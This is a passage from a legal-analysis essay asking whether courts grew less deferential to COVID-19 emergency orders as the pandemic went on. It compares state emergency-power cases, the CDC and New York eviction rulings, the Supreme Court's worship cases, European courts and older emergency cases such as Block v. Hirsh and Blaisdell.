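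Evers relied on changed conditions and updated the findings at the top of his declarations. Jeré Fabick, a businessman and Republican donor, sued. On 31 March 2021 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against the governor by 4–3. According to Moore's *Fabick v. Evers* (2021), the court held that a governor may not declare several emergencies based on the same condition. Justice Brian Hagedorn wrote that a governor can't avoid the limit by "modest updates" to a declaration's opening clauses (quoted in the MacIver Institute's *State Supreme Court Ends Evers' Never-Ending Emergency Orders*).

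Hagedorn had dissented in *Palm* and would have left the stay-at-home order in place, so he wasn't simply hostile to pandemic restrictions. He wrote in *Fabick* that the case was about whether the governor had acted lawfully, not wisely. The emergency he struck down had only five days left, but the ruling mattered because it prevented Evers from declaring the next one.

In November 2020 the Kentucky Supreme Court upheld Governor Andy Beshear's orders, finding that he had properly invoked his emergency powers (JURIST's *Kentucky Supreme Court upholds governor's COVID-19 mandates* (2020)). Early in 2021 the legislature passed several bills over his veto. One set a new 30-day limit on emergency orders unless the legislature renewed them, and another let businesses and schools ignore state rules if they followed federal health guidance, according to Louisville Public Media (2021). Beshear sued,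 arguing that the new laws intruded on the governor's powers, and a trial judge temporarily blocked them.

On 21 August 2021, in *Cameron v. Beshear*, the Kentucky Supreme Court ordered the trial judge to lift the block on the time limit for Governor Beshear's emergency orders. Insurance Journal's *Kentucky Supreme Court Rules to Limit Governor's COVID Emergency Powers* (2021) notes that the Delta variant was causing a surge in cases and hospital admissions at the time, so the limit took effect as the danger was growing.

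The court ruled only that the legislature had passed the laws lawfully. It did not decide whether the 30-day limit was constitutional, because the lawyers had not fully argued that point. Two of the seven justices wrote separately that the time limits raised "serious constitutional questions", according to the Federalist Society's account.

Kentucky is a useful test of what changed during the pandemic, because the same court ruled for the same governor in November and against him nine months later. The legislature had rewritten the law in between, which is enough to explain the different outcome without assuming that the court had grown impatient.

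### The federal eviction moratorium

The federal eviction ban is the clearest example of an order that outlasted the authority behind it. For a while, its expiry date also helped the government defend it in court.

In March 2020 Congress barred evictions for 120 days from homes with federal support, such as federally backed mortgages. That ban expired in July and Congress did not renew it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then imposed its own ban, which covered all rented homes in the country and carried criminal penalties. It was due to end on 31 December. Congress extended it by one month, and the CDC then extended it alone, first through March, then June, then July 2021.

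The CDC relied on a section of a 1944 statute. The section's first sentence lets the agency make regulations it judges necessary to stop disease from spreading between states. The second lists examples, including inspection, fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of contaminated animals or articles, and ends with "other measures". Officials had mostly used the section to quarantine infected people and ban the sale of animals that carry disease, such as small turtles with salmonella.

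Landlords and estate agents from Alabama and Georgia sued. In May 2021 a federal trial judge in Washington held that the statute didn't authorize the ban, but she stayed her ruling while the government appealed, so the ban continued. The landlords asked the Supreme Court to lift the stay, and on 29 June it refused by a vote of 5–4.

In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), Justice Kavanaugh cast a deciding vote in the U.S. Supreme Court to leave the CDC's eviction ban in place, even though he thought the agency had exceeded its authority. He explained in a one-paragraph concurrence that the CDC planned to end the ban on 31 July, and that the remaining weeks would give officials time to distribute rental aid in a more orderly way. He added that the CDC would need "clear and specific congressional authorization" to extend the ban past that date.

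A judge may leave an order in force even when he believes it is unlawful, because a court deciding whether to lift a stay also weighs the harm to each side. Kavanaugh had reason to think that ending the order suddenly would put people out of their homes shortly before rental aid arrived. Leaving it in place meant that landlords lost another month of rent. His vote depended on the government's plan to end the order, and he had told the government what would happen if it didn't.

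Congress did not act, and the ban expired on 31 July. Three days later, after protests by Representative Cori Bush and others, the CDC imposed a new ban until 3 October, covering only counties with substantial or high transmission. The trial judge said the landlords now deserved to win, but she thought an earlier appeals court decision bound her. On 20 August the D.C. Circuit (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington, again refused to lift the stay. By then the appeals courts disagreed, and the Congressional Research Service (2021) reports that courts in some parts of the country were declining to enforce the new ban.

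On 26 August the Supreme Court lifted the stay by 6–3, which ended the ban. Kavanaugh and Chief Justice Roberts now joined the four justices who had been willing to lift it in June.

The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Alabama Assn. of Realtors* (August 2021) read the statute's first sentence in light of its second. Fumigation and quarantine act on the disease directly, whereas an eviction spreads disease between states only if the tenant moves to another state while infected. The majority also expected Congress to speak clearly before an agency used a power of such economic and political importance. The eviction ban covered at least 80 percent of the country, and between 6 and 17 million tenants were at risk of eviction. If the CDC could do this, the majority asked, could it also order free grocery deliveries to the sick, or make manufacturers supply free computers to people working from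 home? The government identified no limit in the section except that the CDC must think a measure necessary.

Justice Breyer had a decent answer on the text. The statute lets the CDC quarantine people, which arguably restricts them more than an eviction ban restricts landlords. He also pointed out that health officials had used eviction bans against influenza in 1920, and that Congress had extended the CDC's ban in December 2020 in a law that named the section the agency relied on. But that extension also supports the other side, because Congress knew about the ban and could have extended it for the rest of the pandemic, yet extended it for only one month.

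The two sides also disagreed about whether the second ban was new. The majority said it differed from the old one only in covering a slightly smaller area. Breyer replied that the new criteria would have covered fewer than 20 percent of counties in late June. The CDC had designed a narrower rule, but by late August, when the Court ruled, the Delta variant had brought more than 90 percent of counties under it.

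The Court left the ban alone in June, when cases were low and falling, but blocked it in August, when there were about 150,000 new cases a day. The majority accepted that the public had a strong interest in fighting Delta but held that this interest could not give the CDC authority it lacked. If the majority read the statute correctly, the CDC had lacked that authority since its first order in 2020, except perhaps in January 2021, when Congress had extended the ban. The ban's approaching end date affected only how urgently the justices thought they had to act.

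The majority also considered the passage of time, but only in deciding whether to lift the stay, after it had concluded that the ban was almost certainly unlawful. It noted that landlords' losses had grown, while the government had gained three more months to distribute the aid. This is a version of the argument that burdens add up, and it is more convincing here than in most cases because the government had justified the delay by a task it could finish.

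### A New York law with nineteen days left

Two weeks before that ruling, the Supreme Court blocked part of a New York law. Unlike the CDC's ban, the law came from a state legislature with police power, and it was due to expire on 31 August 2021.

Under the New York law, a tenant could stop an eviction by signing a sworn statement that the pandemic had caused financial hardship. The landlord generally could not dispute the statement or get a hearing until the law expired. On 12 August 2021, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chrysafis v. Marks* that this denied landlords due process because it made tenants the judges of their own cases. The Court left in place another New York law, under which a court examined the tenant's income and savings before deciding whether the hardship was real.

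Breyer, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, argued that New York had only delayed the landlords' hearings, and that less than three weeks of the delay remained. He added that small landlords had some protection from foreclosure and that the state was handing out more than $2 billion that could go towards unpaid rent. If New York extended the law unchanged, the landlords could ask the Court again to block it.

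This is close to Kavanaugh's reasoning in June, yet he did not note a dissent in the New York case and presumably voted to block the law. The federal ban had 32 days left when he voted to leave it in place, and New York's had 19. The New York landlords should also have had the harder task, because they needed an injunction, while the landlords in the federal case only wanted the Court to lift a stay.

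A near expiry date didn't save the New York law, and the unsigned order didn't explain why the Court had treated the CDC's ban differently. New York had already moved its end date once, so the justices may not have believed the new one. The CDC had also brought back its own ban nine days earlier, which probably made expiry dates harder to trust. Or perhaps the majority thought that denying a landlord a hearing was a worse wrong than subjecting one to an agency acting without authority.

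### What counts as a new emergency

Officials who re-declared an emergency or reissued an order lost in Michigan, Wisconsin and the Supreme Court, but some of these cases were easier to decide than others. In Michigan, Governor Whitmer ended an emergency and declared the same one again that day. She could not point to any change in between, and no justice agreed with her on the 1976 statute.

Evers declared his second emergency 80 days after his first ended. The best argument for him is that a danger can fade and return. If a river flooded a town in March and again in July, the 60-day limit on the first emergency would not stop the governor from declaring another, and a second wave of infections seems similar to a second flood. Three of the seven Wisconsin justices would have ruled for him.

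The comparison with a flood is weaker than it looks, though, because the water goes down between floods, whereas the coronavirus was present in Wisconsin throughout and Evers's later declarations followed one another without a break. If every rise in cases starts a new 60 days, the governor decides when the limit applies, and it has practically no effect. Hagedorn's majority thought the legislature had kept for itself the choice to extend an emergency or let it end, even if the threat remained.

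A new variant is a harder case, and *Fabick* doesn't really settle it. Delta was more than twice as contagious as earlier variants, according to the CDC figures that Breyer cited, which is more than a modest update to the findings. But it caused the same disease, so a court that asks whether the underlying condition is the same could easily say yes. The eviction ruling doesn't help answer this question, because the majority thought the CDC had never had the power to ban evictions, and a new danger could not have given it that power.

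### What a legislature's vote would have changed

| Measure | What the legislature had done | Would its approval have saved the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin's stay-at-home order | Sued to end it | Probably, if it had put the restrictions in a statute |
| Oregon's emergency orders | Left the emergency running | Not needed |
| Michigan's emergency orders | Extended the emergency to 30 April 2020 and no further | Yes, under the 1976 statute |
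| Wisconsin's repeated emergencies | Never extended one | Yes |
| Kentucky's emergency orders | Capped them at 30 days | Yes, by renewing them |
| Federal eviction ban | Extended it once, for a month | Yes, as far as authority goes |
| New York's eviction law | Passed it | No |

The governors who lost in state court could not get this approval. The legislatures of Michigan, Wisconsin and Kentucky disagreed with their governors, and the courts were mostly deciding which branch had final authority. Markman noted that his ruling left the governor and the legislature many ways to work together, which was legally true. Several states later shortened their emergencies by statute.

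Much therefore depends on what happens when a legislature does nothing. Inaction favoured the governor in Oregon, where an emergency continued until someone ended it, but favoured the people suing in Wisconsin, where an emergency ended unless the legislature extended it. The same inaction can leave a mask requirement in force in one state and not in the other. Until voters changed it in 2021, Pennsylvania's rule favoured the governor even more than Oregon's, because he could ignore a vote to end the emergency.

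When an emergency power has no time limit, courts also have to interpret a legislature's failure to act. The majority in the eviction case counted it against the government that Congress was warned in June but did not act before the ban expired. Although that inaction reasonably suggests what Congress was able to pass, it is weak evidence of what a law from 1944 means.

New York is the only one of these cases in which the legislature had approved the measure before the court ruled. Its approval didn't help, because the problem was that the law denied landlords a hearing. Congress could have saved the CDC's ban by approving it unchanged, but New York had to change its law. Kathy Hochul, who was about to become governor, promised to work with the legislature on a stronger one, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Blocks Enforcement Of NY Anti-Eviction Law*. About three weeks later the state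 revised the law to let landlords challenge a tenant's claim of hardship, according to the blogger captcrisis (2025) in *Today in Supreme Court History*.

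## Whether time or other causes explain the change

Officials should arguably produce better evidence as an emergency goes on, but judges may have changed their rulings for other reasons. In May 2020 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to leave California's attendance cap in force, and in November it voted 5–4 to block New York's caps. No justice switched sides between the two rulings, though at least one should have if the justices had lost patience during those six months.

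### How each justice voted

| Justice | *South Bay*, May 2020 | *Roman Catholic Diocese*, November 2020 | Second *South Bay*, February 2021 (indoor ban) | *Tandon*, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Alito | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Gorsuch | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Kavanaugh | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Barrett | Not yet on the Court | Block | Block | Block |
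| Roberts | Leave in force | Leave in force | Block | Leave in force |
| Breyer | Leave in force | Leave in force | Leave in force | Leave in force |
| Sotomayor | Leave in force | Leave in force | Leave in force | Leave in force |
| Kagan | Leave in force | Leave in force | Leave in force | Leave in force |
| Ginsburg | Leave in force | Died in September 2020 | – | – |

New York's caps of 10 and 25 people were much tighter than California's, so a justice inclined to switch sides had a good reason to. But each of the eight justices who sat in both cases voted the same way both times. Four of them had set out their views in dissent as late as July, and those views became law within a month of Barrett's confirmation, when she cast the fifth vote to block New York's caps. Vladeck concludes that only Ginsburg's death and Barrett's appointment made the change possible.

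The same four justices had wanted to revisit the law on religion before the pandemic began. In 2019 Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh signed a short opinion hinting that the Court should reconsider *Employment Division v. Smith*. In February 2020 the Court agreed to hear the Philadelphia foster-care case, in which the agency asked it to overrule *Smith*. These justices, who were one vote short of a majority, didn't need a long emergency to persuade them.

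Chief Justice Roberts's votes are the best evidence that time mattered, but the severity of the restrictions could also explain them. In May 2020 he voted to leave California's cap on worship attendance alone, and eight months later, in February 2021, he voted to block the state's ban on indoor worship. Fabbrini (2023), in *Covid-19, Human Rights, and Judicial Review in Transatlantic Perspective*, treats this as a changed vote and as support for the view that courts tighten their review as an emergency continues. But California's rules had changed too. In February Roberts blocked the ban but left in place a 25% cap, much like the one he had accepted in May. A judge who cared only about severity would have voted the same way, whatever the date. Two months later, Roberts voted against relief in *Tandon*.

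Kavanaugh, if anything, became more tolerant of the restrictions. He would have blocked California's cap on worship attendance in May 2020, but in February 2021 he voted to keep the 25% cap. A change in the rules probably explains this too, since by February most shops in the same areas were also capped at 25%.

Barrett's appointment explains only part of the change. If Ginsburg had lived and voted with Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan each time, and everyone else had voted as they did, New York would have kept its caps and California its three-household limit, both by 5–4. California would still have lost its ban on indoor worship, because Roberts would have been the fifth vote against it. Roberts also had doubts about New York's caps, and if they had still applied to the churches that sued, he might have voted to block them even without Barrett on the Court.

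Justice Barrett's appointment explains when the change came and how far it went, including the strict equal-treatment rules in *Tandon*. The Supreme Court might well have blocked the most extreme limits on worship even without her.

### Other claims before the same justices

If the justices had become less patient with emergency orders in general, people with other complaints should have started winning too. Mostly they didn't. According to Vladeck, in the term that began in October 2020 the Court refused every request for an emergency injunction that had nothing to do with religion, with one exception, the New York landlords. In just over four months of the same term it issued six such injunctions for worship. (The landlords who defeated the federal eviction ban asked the Court to lift a stay, so they don't appear in this count.)

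Prisoners who argued that prisons were doing too little to protect them from the virus fared badly throughout the pandemic. The Court repeatedly refused to intervene, even as conditions grew worse. These prisoners wanted more precautions rather than fewer, but judges who turned them away were still deferring to officials' judgment about how to handle the disease. Some of their claims were presumably weaker than the churches' claims, but the emergency had lasted just as long for both groups, so its age can't explain why prisoners lost and churches won.

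Two rulings on federal vaccine rules, issued on the same day in January 2022, come closer to a controlled comparison. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had told employers with at least 100 staff to make workers get vaccinated or take regular tests. Another agency had required vaccination for staff at health facilities that receive federal money. The Court blocked the OSHA rule by 6–3 and allowed the health-worker rule by 5–4, with Roberts and Kavanaugh in the majority both times. The virus, the vaccines and the date were the same in both cases, and the rulings depended on what Congress had authorized each agency to do.

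### What the case counts show

Nine justices are a small sample, and most pandemic lawsuits never reached them. *Constitutional Challenges to Public Health Orders in Federal Courts during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Mok and Posner, 2022) examined federal challenges to health orders on civil-liberties grounds other than religion, and found that governments lost 14.2 percent of these cases up to 27 January 2022. In an earlier version, which Posner summarized on his website, the figure was 13.7 percent up to 29 June 2021. The rate hardly changed over those seven months, even though they included the first major disputes over vaccine mandates.

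Posner and Mok (2021), in *During covid, judges' partisan splits become clear*, combined more than 150 cases they had collected with 38 religion cases collected by another legal scholar, Zalman Rothschild. Courts struck down orders in about 20 percent of all these cases, but the share fell from 30.4 percent in spring 2020 to 10.8 percent afterward. If courts had deferred most at the start and less over time, that share should have risen.

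This doesn't show that judges became more deferential, because the cases also changed. In spring 2020 some governors closed churches outright or used the emergency to stop abortions, and clinics won several of their cases. Later orders were mostly milder, so a judge who was equally deferential in April and October would have ruled for the government more often in October. The figures are therefore a poor measure of judges' deference, but they do make it hard to believe that challengers did steadily better over time.

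Some of the percentages are slightly uncertain. The newspaper article gives a success rate of 12.7 percent for non-religious claims, a point lower than the research article's figure for the same months. It also reports that religious organizations won 37.4 percent of the time. No whole number of wins out of 38 produces that percentage, so the figure may be based on judges' votes rather than cases. Errors this small couldn't explain a gap of almost 25 points between religious and other claims.

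Vladeck's more basic objection is that Mok and Posner treated preliminary rulings, made before a full hearing, as decisions about whether the order was lawful. Most of the rulings they counted were of this kind. They reasoned that a judge at this stage must consider whether the challenger is likely to win. Vladeck answers that the judge must also weigh the harm of blocking the order against the harm of leaving it in force. Such a ruling should not be counted as a government victory on the law, because a judge may leave an order in place while thinking it is probably unlawful, as Kavanaugh did with the eviction ban in June 2021.

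He also thinks the study badly undercounts the Supreme Court's work. It leaves out the religion cases, which were most of the cases in which the Court stepped in, and every order without a majority opinion, so only four Supreme Court rulings remained. Fabbrini takes the study's finding that challengers won 75 percent of the time at the Supreme Court as a sign of how partisan the Court is, but that figure means they won three of four cases.

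Vladeck is right about the coding, but his objection doesn't help the argument that deference wore off with time. In spring 2020, nobody knew what would happen if a court blocked an order, so judges had the most reason then to worry about the harm of doing so. If that worry often led them to leave doubtful orders in place, the coding should make governments look especially successful in those months, but they did worse then than at any other time.

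According to Stanford Health Policy, Michelle Mello, Wendy Parmet and David Jiang looked for decisions between March 2020 and March 2023 in which a challenger won on at least one claim about a COVID-19 order. They found 112, out of more than 1,000 lawsuits, so challengers won about one case in nine at most. (The list is public as Mello, Jiang and Parmet's *Cases Dataset (Stata format)* (2024).) Because the study covers only wins, it can't show whether challengers' odds improved over time, but it does show which arguments worked. Most of the winners relied on religious liberty or argued that an official or agency had exceeded its legal authority. Neither argument gets stronger as an emergency gets older, unless the statute itself sets a time limit.

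### Judges' party and the right at stake

Rothschild found that judges appointed by Republican presidents sided with religious organizations almost two-thirds of the time. Trump appointees did so 82.1 percent of the time, and judges appointed by Democrats never did. In ordinary disputes about closed businesses, Posner and Mok found little difference between Republican and Democratic appointees, because nearly all judges sided with the government.

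The pattern reversed for orders restricting abortion, which Democratic appointees mostly opposed. Republican appointees mostly opposed the closure of gun ranges, though there were few cases of either kind. Judges' deference varied with the right an order restricted, and who had appointed them made a good deal of difference to which rights they took most seriously, so neither group was consistently more willing to trust officials in an emergency.

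But the appointing president's party was far from a perfect predictor of how a judge would rule. Eric Komitee, the trial judge who first refused to block New York's caps for the Catholic diocese, was a Trump appointee, and he cited Roberts's concurrence. In *Tandon*, three Republican appointees on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, voted 2–1 to leave California's limit on home gatherings in force. Both decisions went to the Supreme Court, which sided with the worshippers.

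Fabbrini makes a similar argument about state judges, many of whom run for election. He writes that the top courts of Wisconsin, Michigan, Pennsylvania and North Carolina all had Republican majorities when they struck down pandemic measures. But Democrats held most of the seats in Pennsylvania and North Carolina. In December 2021, Pennsylvania's majority-Democratic court struck down a school mask requirement issued by a Democratic governor's health department.

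Judges' party also can't explain a change over time unless the judges change. The Supreme Court's membership changed in October 2020, and the lower courts then had to follow its new majority. The Court soon began telling them to reconsider their refusals to block limits on worship. In *Tandon* the majority complained that it was rejecting the Ninth Circuit's analysis of California's worship limits for the fifth time. A church's win in a lower court after that is weak evidence that the judge had become less willing to defer to the governor.

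### Belgium, Germany and France

European courts reviewed similar bans on worship without a change of judges comparable to Barrett's appointment. If they also became stricter in reviewing those bans over time, a change of judges can't be the whole explanation.

Fabbrini collected 303 rulings by top courts up to 30 June 2023. The US Supreme Court issued 22 of them, American state supreme courts 68 (including 14 he marks as irrelevant), and the top courts of EU countries 208. The other five came from the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights. He left out Hungary and Poland because he no longer considers their constitutional courts independent. He read a selection of the rulings closely and did not calculate success rates by period, so his study describes particular courts better than it measures a trend.

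He concludes that time played a key role on both sides of the Atlantic. He gets a few American details wrong, and the most important mistake favours this conclusion. He reports the New York ruling and *Tandon* as 6–3 decisions when both were 5–4, which makes it look as if Roberts had already changed sides in November 2020. He also dates the Nevada casino case to May 2020 instead of July.

His European examples are more useful. Belgium's Council of State, its top administrative court, rejected a challenge to church closures on 28 May 2020, but on 8 December it struck down restrictions on worship as disproportionate. The interval is about the same as in the American cases, which fits the idea that courts grow stricter with time.

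Germany's Constitutional Court moved much faster. On 10 April 2020 it accepted a state's ban on all religious gatherings, and by 29 April it had decided that such a ban was too broad and had to allow exceptions. Nineteen days is too short for the kind of patience that Justice Alito or Judge Stickman described to have run out. The German judges may have learned something in those weeks, or they may have thought harder about a question they had first answered in a hurry.

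The French Council of State tightened its review more than once, seemingly in response to each wave of infections rather than to the time since the pandemic began. It upheld the national lockdown in March 2020 but required more proportionate limits on worship in May. When infections rose again in autumn, it allowed a complete ban on religious services on 7 November, then found the limits on access to places of worship disproportionate on 29 November. In March 2021 it again upheld restrictions on religious gatherings.

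These rulings show that a court can become stricter about restrictions on worship without any change in its membership. European judges generally ask whether a restriction is proportionate to its purpose, so they can demand slightly more justification each time. American judges usually have to choose between a test the state nearly always passes and one it nearly always fails. That may be one reason the American change was so abrupt and depended so much on a single vote.

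Even in Belgium, the stricter review hardly extended beyond worship. Fabbrini lists ten rulings on business closures and lockdown rules that the Council of State issued after its December 2020 rulings in favor of worshippers, and challengers won only one of the ten.

In Austria, by contrast, challengers won less often as the pandemic went on. Of the Constitutional Court rulings that Fabbrini lists, they won all seven from 2020, five of the thirteen from 2021 and none of the six from 2022. The early orders failed because the government had not met the legal requirements for adopting them. The court explained what was missing, officials justified later restrictions better, and the court then accepted most of them. If officials learn from losing, courts may uphold more restrictions as an emergency goes on without becoming more deferential.

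### A German court changes its mind in eight days

Germany's lower courts issued enough rulings to count, but the two studies that counted them got different results. Berger (2022) summarizes both in *Proportionality, Evidence and the COVID-19-Jurisprudence in Germany*. The legal scholar Klafki found that challengers won more often over the summer of 2020 and that judges examined restrictions more closely. Her data stop at the end of October, just before a second round of closures. Kruse and Langner used software to analyse administrative court rulings from March 2020 to September 2021. They found that people claiming a violation of their liberty won 18 percent of the time, the same as before the pandemic. Berger warns that an unchanged rate can hide a change in what is at stake, since a win over a protest march is not the same as a win that reopens every school.

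He also describes two rulings that test the duration argument. The eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt required hotel guests from high-infection areas to show a negative test no more than 48 hours old. On 27 October 2020 the state's higher administrative court ruled for a hotel owner who objected. It said that officials had to review restrictions more rigorously the longer they lasted, and that the state had not shown that hotels were spreading the virus.

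The next day, the federal and state governments agreed to close hotels altogether. On 4 November the same court upheld the closure, although it was harsher than the measure the court had just rejected. The judges still thought hotels were not driving the pandemic, but they reasoned that hotels could not be ruled out because more than 75 percent of infections could not be traced. Within eight days, the burden of proving whether hotels were safe had effectively shifted from the state to the hotel owner.

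Infections had been rising since September, and the court relied on the same public health agency both times. Berger thinks the national decision to close hotels explains the change, and a better explanation is hard to find. The court's remark about duration may have been sincere, but it mattered little once politicians had declared a new crisis.

### Trust in experts

Fabbrini's other explanation is that American judges trust experts less than European judges do. Top courts in the EU upheld vaccine mandates in every country where people challenged them, except Slovenia. In early 2023, Italy's Constitutional Court issued rulings that relied heavily on data from the medical authorities, while admitting that scientific knowledge changes. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, blocked the OSHA rule. Fabbrini connects this with public health becoming a partisan issue in the United States.

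He concedes that the contrast rests mostly on one ruling, and that the Court decided it by interpreting a statute. His choice of cases also exaggerates the contrast, because he looked only at top courts and left out the American federal appeals courts that upheld vaccine mandates one after another.

Posner and Mok, who are critical of American judges, found that those who struck down health orders rarely rejected the science. They usually objected that the orders favoured some people unfairly. In Pennsylvania, for example, a federal judge called it arbitrary to close a shop that sold only furniture while letting a Walmart that sold food and furniture stay open. In New York, a judge blocked a ban on ticketed music events because the state had not restricted trivia nights in the same way.

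Distrust of experts may explain some of the worship votes, especially in *Tandon*, where the majority disregarded the trial judge's findings about the risks of meeting in private homes. But it can't explain why the Court changed direction in November 2020, because the four justices who might have felt it had already voted against California that May.

### Vaccine mandates after 2021

Vaccine mandates are a hard test of deference because they came late in the emergency, they affect a person's own body, and opponents raised many arguments about the evidence. If courts had generally stopped trusting officials by then, we would expect governments to have lost many of these cases.

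Instead, governments won most of these cases, usually with the help of *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, the 1905 smallpox case. The most prominent recent ruling is the full Ninth Circuit's decision in *Health Freedom Defense Fund v. Carvalho* on 31 July 2025. School employees in Los Angeles had challenged a requirement that they be vaccinated against COVID-19. They alleged that the vaccines only reduce symptoms and don't stop people catching or spreading the virus, which would make them medical treatments rather than the kind of vaccine at issue in *Jacobson*. A three-judge panel had let the claim go ahead. The full court ruled against the employees 8–2, and one other judge thought there was nothing left to decide.

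The majority applied rational basis review. It said the school district didn't have to prove that the vaccines prevented transmission, only that officials could reasonably have concluded that the vaccines protected people's health. According to Bexis, the court cited six other federal appeals courts that had also relied on *Jacobson* in cases about COVID-19 vaccine mandates. State courts relied on *Jacobson* too. In 2024 Connecticut's supreme court used it to reject a challenge to the state's decision to end religious exemptions from school vaccination.

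The Supreme Court mostly stayed out of disputes over state and local mandates. In January 2023 it declined to hear a challenge to Chicago's mandate for city employees (PHL Watch, *January, 2023*, 2023). A refusal to hear a case doesn't mean the justices agree with the ruling below, but this one left the mandate's opponents without a remedy.

Wiley worried that the Court's rejection of the suspension reading in November 2020 had cast doubt on *Jacobson* as a whole. The vaccine rulings suggest the damage was limited. Most of these courts treated *Jacobson* as an ordinary case about rational basis review, in line with the ordinary-review reading. Judges no longer needed to set the usual tests aside, because under those tests there is no specially protected right to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic.

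Business owners also kept losing in 2021, when the supreme courts of Connecticut, New Mexico and North Dakota rejected constitutional challenges to governors' restrictions on businesses and gatherings. Wiley said in Fox Business' *Challenges to COVID-19 lockdowns have been mostly losing in court* that courts had been more lenient than she would have predicted before the pandemic. According to the same report, judges examined limits on worship and abortion most closely.

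American courts' deference fell suddenly for restrictions on worship and hardly changed for business closures and vaccine mandates. "Erosion" is therefore a poor description of the general pattern, because it suggests a gradual decline across all kinds of orders.

The word "decline" fits federal agencies somewhat better. The Supreme Court ended the CDC's eviction ban in August 2021 and blocked the OSHA rule five months later, both times by reading a broad statute narrowly. But the trend began before the pandemic and continued outside it. In 2022 the Court used similar reasoning to limit the Environmental Protection Agency's power over air pollution. Parmet, in *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of Public Health Law*, blames the conservative legal movement and an increasingly sceptical judiciary for public health law's present troubles. If she is right, courts would doubt an agency's authority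 to issue a sweeping emergency order about as much on the first day of a new crisis as a year into it.

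## Whether an expiry date makes courts more tolerant

Officials who defended pandemic orders often told judges that the orders would soon end. The argument helped the federal eviction moratorium in June 2021 but didn't save New York's eviction law that August. American courts had been hearing the same argument for about a century, mostly from governments that controlled rents or stopped lenders from foreclosing on mortgages. Those older cases give a better idea of how much an end date influences judges.

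### Four kinds of sunset

A sunset is a provision that ends a law, power or order on a set date unless someone renews it. As Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation*, the only formal difference between a temporary law and a permanent one is that the temporary law lapses if nobody acts. It therefore matters a great deal who has to act, and arrangements called "sunsets" differ on this point.

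| What expires | Who can keep it going | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A single order | The official who issued it | Texas's order postponing medical procedures to 21 April 2020 |
| The power to issue orders | The legislature, by passing another law | Surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 |
| A declared emergency that the executive can renew | The governor or president alone | Pennsylvania until 2021 (90 days) |
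| A declared emergency that only the legislature can renew | The legislature | Michigan's 1976 statute (28 days) |

A judge learns little from hearing that a closure is temporary unless she knows whether the order, the declared emergency, or the statute behind it will expire. Suppose a governor declares an emergency and closes gyms for 30 days. If only the order expires, the governor can sign an identical one on day 31, and the gym owners are no better off. If the emergency lapses unless the legislature extends it, every order that depends on it lapses too, and the governor needs a legislative majority to keep the gyms closed. If the statute that lets governors declare emergencies expires, no governor can use it to close gyms in the next epidemic either.

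End dates can also be fixed or conditional. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) gives examples of both from the federal pandemic laws, where some ended on a named day and others ended with "the national emergency". A conditional end date can be no firmer than the process for deciding that the emergency is over.

### Rents in Washington

The First World War brought many government workers to Washington, D.C., and rents rose. In October 1919 Congress set up a commission to fix fair rents in the city. Tenants could stay after their leases ended as long as they kept paying rent, but an owner who wanted the property for himself or his family could recover it on 30 days' notice. The law was to expire after two years. Hirsh, who had bought a building in the city, sued to remove Block, a tenant whose lease had run out. In *Block v. Hirsh* (1921), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4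 for Block.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "a limit in time, to tide over a passing trouble," may justify a law that courts could not uphold as a permanent change. This is the clearest support in these cases for the idea that an expiry date makes courts more tolerant. But Holmes also reasoned that housing is a necessity, that relatively few people controlled the space in Washington, and that the commission had to allow landlords a reasonable rent. One can't tell from the opinion whether the law would have failed without its end date.

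The four dissenters thought a court should judge a power by everything it allows, not just by how it is likely to be used. On that view the two-year limit offered no protection, because if Congress could override a lease for two years, it could do so again. Congress went on to extend the law twice. In August 1921 it extended the law to 22 May 1922, and on that day it added two more years, declaring that the emergency "still exists".

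In August 1922 the commission cut the rents at the Chastleton, a Washington apartment house. Its new owners argued that the emergency of 1919 was over. Holmes again wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924). He said courts owe respect to a legislature's statement about present conditions but need not accept an obvious mistake. He called a statement about the future only "prophecy". A law that depends on an emergency may stop operating when the emergency ends, even if the expiry date Congress set has not arrived.

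Holmes noted that the government now needed fewer workers and that builders had apparently been busy. The law had a month left to run, but he wrote that if the only question had been whether it was valid on the day of the ruling, the Court would have had to say that it had ceased to operate. But the commission's order was nearly two years old, so the Court sent the case back for a trial judge to find out what conditions had been like in 1922.

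Congress had won in 1921 partly by presenting the law as a response to a temporary emergency, and in 1924 Holmes held Congress to that description. Legislators were slower to believe that the emergency had ended. According to the Congressional Record (1924), the House took up a resolution a week later that would let members propose another declaration that the emergency "still exists and continues".

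As in the pandemic cases, new judges are a rival explanation. The legal historian Robert Post notes that President Warren Harding appointed four justices in little more than two years, and that people at the time saw an abrupt shift in the Court's attitude to social legislation. Three of the five justices who had upheld the rent law were gone by 1924. Still, Holmes wrote both opinions, and nobody dissented from sending the owners' case back, though Justice Louis Brandeis would have decided it on the narrower ground that the owners had not received proper notice. New colleagues may have made the result easier to reach, but Holmes, at least, applied the idea of a passing emergency consistently.

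### Mortgages in Minnesota and New York

The Constitution forbids states to pass any law "impairing the obligation of contracts", and a law that stops a lender from collecting on a mortgage seems to do that. In April 1933, as lenders foreclosed on farms and homes across Minnesota, the state let judges give borrowers more time to buy back a property after a foreclosure sale. The law was to last only as long as the emergency, and in no case beyond 1 May 1935.

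The Blaisdells' lender bought their Minneapolis house at a foreclosure sale in May 1932 for $3,700.98. They had a year to buy it back but couldn't raise the money. A judge extended the deadline to 1 May 1935, provided they paid $40 a month, a reasonable rent for the house. In *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the extension 5–4.

Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "emergency does not create power", but that it may provide the occasion for using a power the state already has. He gave five grounds for upholding the law:

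1. There was a real emergency.
2. The law protected society in general rather than a few individuals.
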